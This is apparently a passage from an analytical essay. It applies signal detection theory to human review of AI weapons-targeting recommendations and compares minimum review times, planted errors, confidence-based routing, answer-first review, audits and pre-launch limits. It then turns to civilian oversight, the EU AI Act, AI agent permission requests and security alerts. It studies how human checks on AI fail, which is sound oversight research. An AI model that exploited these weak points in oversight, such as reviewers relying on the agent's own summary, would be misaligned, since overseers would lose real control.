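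This design needs little experimental support, because its effect follows from what the system does when nobody acts. It does not make reviewers better at noticing errors, though, and a crew that keeps losing targets because time runs out may start approving them early.

### A minimum review time

A minimum review time is meant to raise d′. In the earlier model, giving the reviewer 60 seconds instead of 20 raised the catch rate from 36% to 62%.

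Studies that Swaroop and colleagues review give this mixed support. Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time relied more on their own knowledge and were less anchored to an AI's advice. But Levy and colleagues found that people annotating clinical records spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong and still did worse on them. Those annotators chose when to take extra time and may have spent it on the hardest cases, so the result is weak evidence about a minimum that applies to every case. It does suggest that extra time helps less when the reviewer has nothing new to look at.

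With a fixed staff, a minimum review time also limits the number of strikes. Ten people working eight hours a day can review 160 targets at half an hour each. A commander who wants 500 strikes a day must find more reviewers, persuade someone to waive the rule, or give up the other 340. This may be the rule's most useful effect, because it makes the consequences of skipping reviews visible before the strikes. Reviewers can still wait out the timer without looking at the screen, so the system should also record which images and documents they opened.

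### Planted errors and warnings

Planting wrong recommendations raises the apparent base rate of errors. The experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on how well this works outside the laboratory. Based on the arithmetic, planting too many can also be nearly as bad as planting none.

In the earlier example, a reviewer who underestimated the error rate caught 11% of errors instead of 62%. Planted errors could correct that underestimate. But if the reviewer already knew that 1 recommendation in 100 was wrong, and planted errors made it seem like 1 in 20, the same reasoning would lead them to catch 92% of errors and veto 46% of valid strikes. Given how they weigh missed errors against vetoed valid strikes, that is hardly better than having no reviewer. The right number of planted errors depends on what reviewers currently believe the error rate is, which an organisation can find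 out by asking them.

A reviewer may approve a planted error, a danger with no counterpart in airport security. The weapon must be unable to act on that error, and this safeguard has to work every time.

An easier measure is to warn reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who were told this were less likely to adopt the AI's bias. One experiment tested whether a general warning could replace the actual error rate. The error rate is more useful to a strike reviewer, because how suspicious the reviewer should be depends on it.

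### Sending only some cases to a person

Agarwal and colleagues used their first set of results to work out how best to divide cases between people and the AI, then tested this in a second experiment. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people. Accuracy was about the same whether or not those people saw the AI's estimate, so most of the benefit came from dividing the cases well.

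In fact-checking, an uncertain case is one where the AI gives odds near 50–50. For strikes, the most useful cases to review are different, because a wrong strike is much worse than a lost valid one. The table compares the best policy without review with review by the person whose d′ is 1.5. It shows losses per 10,000 recommendations, measured in lost valid strikes, and counts each wrong strike as 50 lost valid strikes.

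| Chance that a recommendation is wrong | Best policy without review | Loss without review | Loss with review | Saved by reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Approve all | 500 | 477 | 23 |
| 1% | Approve all | 5,000 | 3,050 | 1,950 |
| 2% | Reject all | 9,800 | 4,490 | 5,310 |
| 10% | Reject all | 9,000 | 7,330 | 1,670 |
| 50% | Reject all | 5,000 | 4,940 | 60 |

A review is most useful when a recommendation has about a 2% chance of being wrong, because approving and rejecting it are then almost equally bad and a little evidence can decide between them. At 50%, the reviewer would almost never find enough evidence to justify the strike. An hour spent reviewing recommendations with a 1% chance of being wrong does about 85 times as much good as an hour spent on those with a 0.1% chance.

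This design depends on the machine's confidence being accurate. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can correct a badly calibrated AI by comparing its estimates with the truth, and can keep doing so if conditions shift slowly. In a war, the truth may take months to establish, and conditions can shift in a day. The software may also assign high confidence to a target based on an outdated database entry. If it had done so for the Minab site, this design would have let the site skip human review. People should therefore also review a random sample of the high-confidence cases to check whether the confidence scores are reliable.

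The design also removes the human decision from most strikes. People who want a person to make every decision to kill will reject it, however well it performs.

### Asking for the human's judgement first

Hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement mainly affects the criterion. In the alien-medicine experiment, people agreed less with poor advice when they answered first, particularly under time pressure.

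Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured the criterion directly. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no help, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed reliably between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present. A recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19, and one with an explanation by 0.34. The criterion of people who explored the evidence with the AI's help stayed close to that of people who had no AI.

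A lower criterion is not necessarily worse. The unaided volunteers were very reluctant to say "yes", with a criterion of about 1.16 on a scale where zero is neutral, so the recommendations moved people towards neutral. A good recommendation is also evidence that a rational person should respond to. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research in which people responded too little. The shift towards "yes" is still a concern for a strike reviewer, because "yes" means that the target is valid. The larger shift with explanations is also a reason to be wary of software that drafts a legal justification for each strike.

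People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge did not affect their criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no immunity. Their experts were members of the public who were good at word puzzles, so it is too early to apply this conclusion to intelligence officers.

Reviews take longer with this design. Volunteers who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. The design may also lead people to reject good advice, since research that Swaroop and colleagues cite suggests that experts consider a recommendation less carefully after working out their own answer. But it gives the organisation a record of what reviewers thought before the machine could influence them. If reviewers still make the same mistakes as the machine, the errors are correlated, and hiding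 the machine's label will not prevent them.

### Auditing vetoes and approvals

Veto rates are easy to collect but can mislead, because they don't show whether reviewers vetoed the right recommendations. If 100 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer vetoes 1% of the recommendations. A reviewer who vetoes 1% at random has the same veto rate but catches only about one error. A target for the number of vetoes would do more harm than good, because a reviewer could meet it without looking at anything.

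An extremely low veto rate is more informative. If testing shows that about 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, and a unit has approved 5,000 in a row, it has probably let about 50 errors through. Its reviewers may have been careless or short of time, or they may have lacked the evidence to catch the errors.

A useful audit also examines a sample of approvals. The reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 approves about 8,800 of 10,000 recommendations, and 38 of those are wrong. A random sample of 1,000 approvals would contain four or five errors. Errors are as rare for the auditors as they were for the reviewer, but the auditors can spend days on a case and use evidence that appeared after the strike. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which people study a system's record over time and change the system rather than stopping individual outputs. It could prevent another wrong strike, though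 it comes too late for the people harmed by the first.

Audits also change incentives. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly. If reviewers know that someone will check their approvals as well as their vetoes, approving everything is no longer the safest choice for their careers.

### Limits set before launch

Limits on where and when a weapon may operate change how many protected people and objects it encounters, so they work even if the reviewer's d′ is zero. They also affect the reviewer. Suppose a smaller search area halves the share of recommendations that are wrong, from 1% to 0.5%. A rational reviewer who knows this will veto less readily, and the share of wrong recommendations they catch will fall from 62% to 43%. Wrong strikes will then fall by only about a quarter, from 38 to 28 per 10,000 recommendations, instead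 of by the half expected if the catch rate had stayed the same.

The rest of the benefit goes to the military, because false vetoes fall from about 1,130 to 470. A government that wants the full reduction in wrong strikes has to ask reviewers to stay as strict as before and accept the lost targets.

The main drawback of limiting a weapon to a permitted area or period is missed opportunities outside it. The argument for such limits rests mostly on the logic of base rates, supported by cases such as Patriot's use in crowded airspace. Planners can check compliance with a limit before anyone fires, but they can't check an operator's attention in advance.

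### The same problem in civilian AI

Many civilian rules also depend on someone noticing when an AI is wrong. Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to this task and include unfair outputs among the errors to be detected. Whether a hiring recommendation is unfair depends on which standard of fairness one adopts. Targeting mostly lacks this difficulty, since a reviewer's opinion doesn't change whether a vehicle is a bus. Until an organisation chooses a standard, it can't count the errors, and so can't calculate a catch rate.

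Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, made a broader objection in 2022 after surveying 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can then make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, evidence that the proposed oversight works, which would be the civilian equivalent of a tested catch rate.

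Official bodies have accepted part of this criticism. EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that organisations often buy an AI because they expect it to outperform human experts, then ask the same experts to supervise it. It also cites cases in which operators identified a system's errors, so the objection doesn't hold everywhere.

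The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The article doesn't specify what share of a system's errors overseers must catch. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to any of the weapons discussed earlier. Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for most of them, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

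The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each catches 62% of false matches and wrongly rejects 11% of true ones, and their errors are independent, the pair will catch about 85% of false matches and wrongly reject about 21% of true ones. If both compare the same blurred photograph with the same passport picture, the second person will add much less.

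### Permission requests and security alerts

AI agents that write software or use a computer on someone's behalf often ask for permission before they act. These requests are frequent and mostly harmless, and the user may know only what the agent has reported. A user who approves a command after reading the agent's summary has the same problem as the officers who checked the Minab target against the database it came from.

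Approval rates are misleading for the same reason that veto rates are. Suppose users approve 95% of requests, and 1 request in 100 would cause harm. They may be stopping every harmful request, along with some they simply didn't want, or they may be refusing 1 in 20 at random and stopping 5% of the harm.

Unlike a missile strike, an agent's action is often something the user can undo. A deleted file may have a backup, and a bad change to a program can be reversed once a test fails. The user can then judge the action by its result, which is much better evidence than was available beforehand. Deleting the backup itself, sending money or publishing private data is closer to firing a missile. A sensible design would require approval only for actions like those. If an agent makes 1,000 requests a day and only 100 concern something irreversible, a user with half an hour for reviews could give each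 of the 100 about 18 seconds, compared with less than two seconds each for all 1,000.

False vetoes also do less harm in many civilian jobs. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, a study of software that recognises pills, notes that a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a missed error could give a patient the wrong medicine. A pharmacist can usually take a second look at a pill, so the criterion for objecting can be very low. A loan officer may have days to review an application. A large number of cases can use up that time, as it did with the target lists, if the organisation gives the loan officer 400 applications to approve by Friday.

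Defending computer networks is closer to war, because there is an opponent and sometimes little time. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites an industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% to be false. On those figures, about 760 alerts a day are real, and a team that chose which alerts to examine at random would miss about 510 of them.

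Those analysts have the opposite problem from the reviewer of a good targeting system. Their alerts are usually false, so they learn to ignore them. But if an AI starts closing the false alerts and explaining its reasons, the people who check its decisions will face the same rare-error problem as the targeting reviewer, because they will be looking for the occasional real attack among thousands of correct dismissals.

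Conklin and colleagues propose a system for submarines, where one sailor may have to watch for intrusions on a network of nearly a thousand devices while also helping to track nearby ships. The system would estimate how busy the sailor is from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of contacts and how often it manoeuvres. The AI would handle more low-value alerts by itself when the sailor was busy, and would pass more alerts to the sailor when the submarine's outside connections made an attack more likely. If communications allowed, it could send a doubtful case to specialists on shore.

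A sailor who sees fewer alerts may come to trust the AI's choices completely. Conklin and colleagues therefore propose logging everything the AI handles alone and requiring the sailor to review a sample regularly. They also suggest judging the system by its catch rate for a given amount of the operator's capacity, a measure that would also suit target review. They have not yet tested the design. Its central assumption is that a submarine's surroundings predict how well its crew reviews alerts, which they describe as a hypothesis to be checked against recorded performance.
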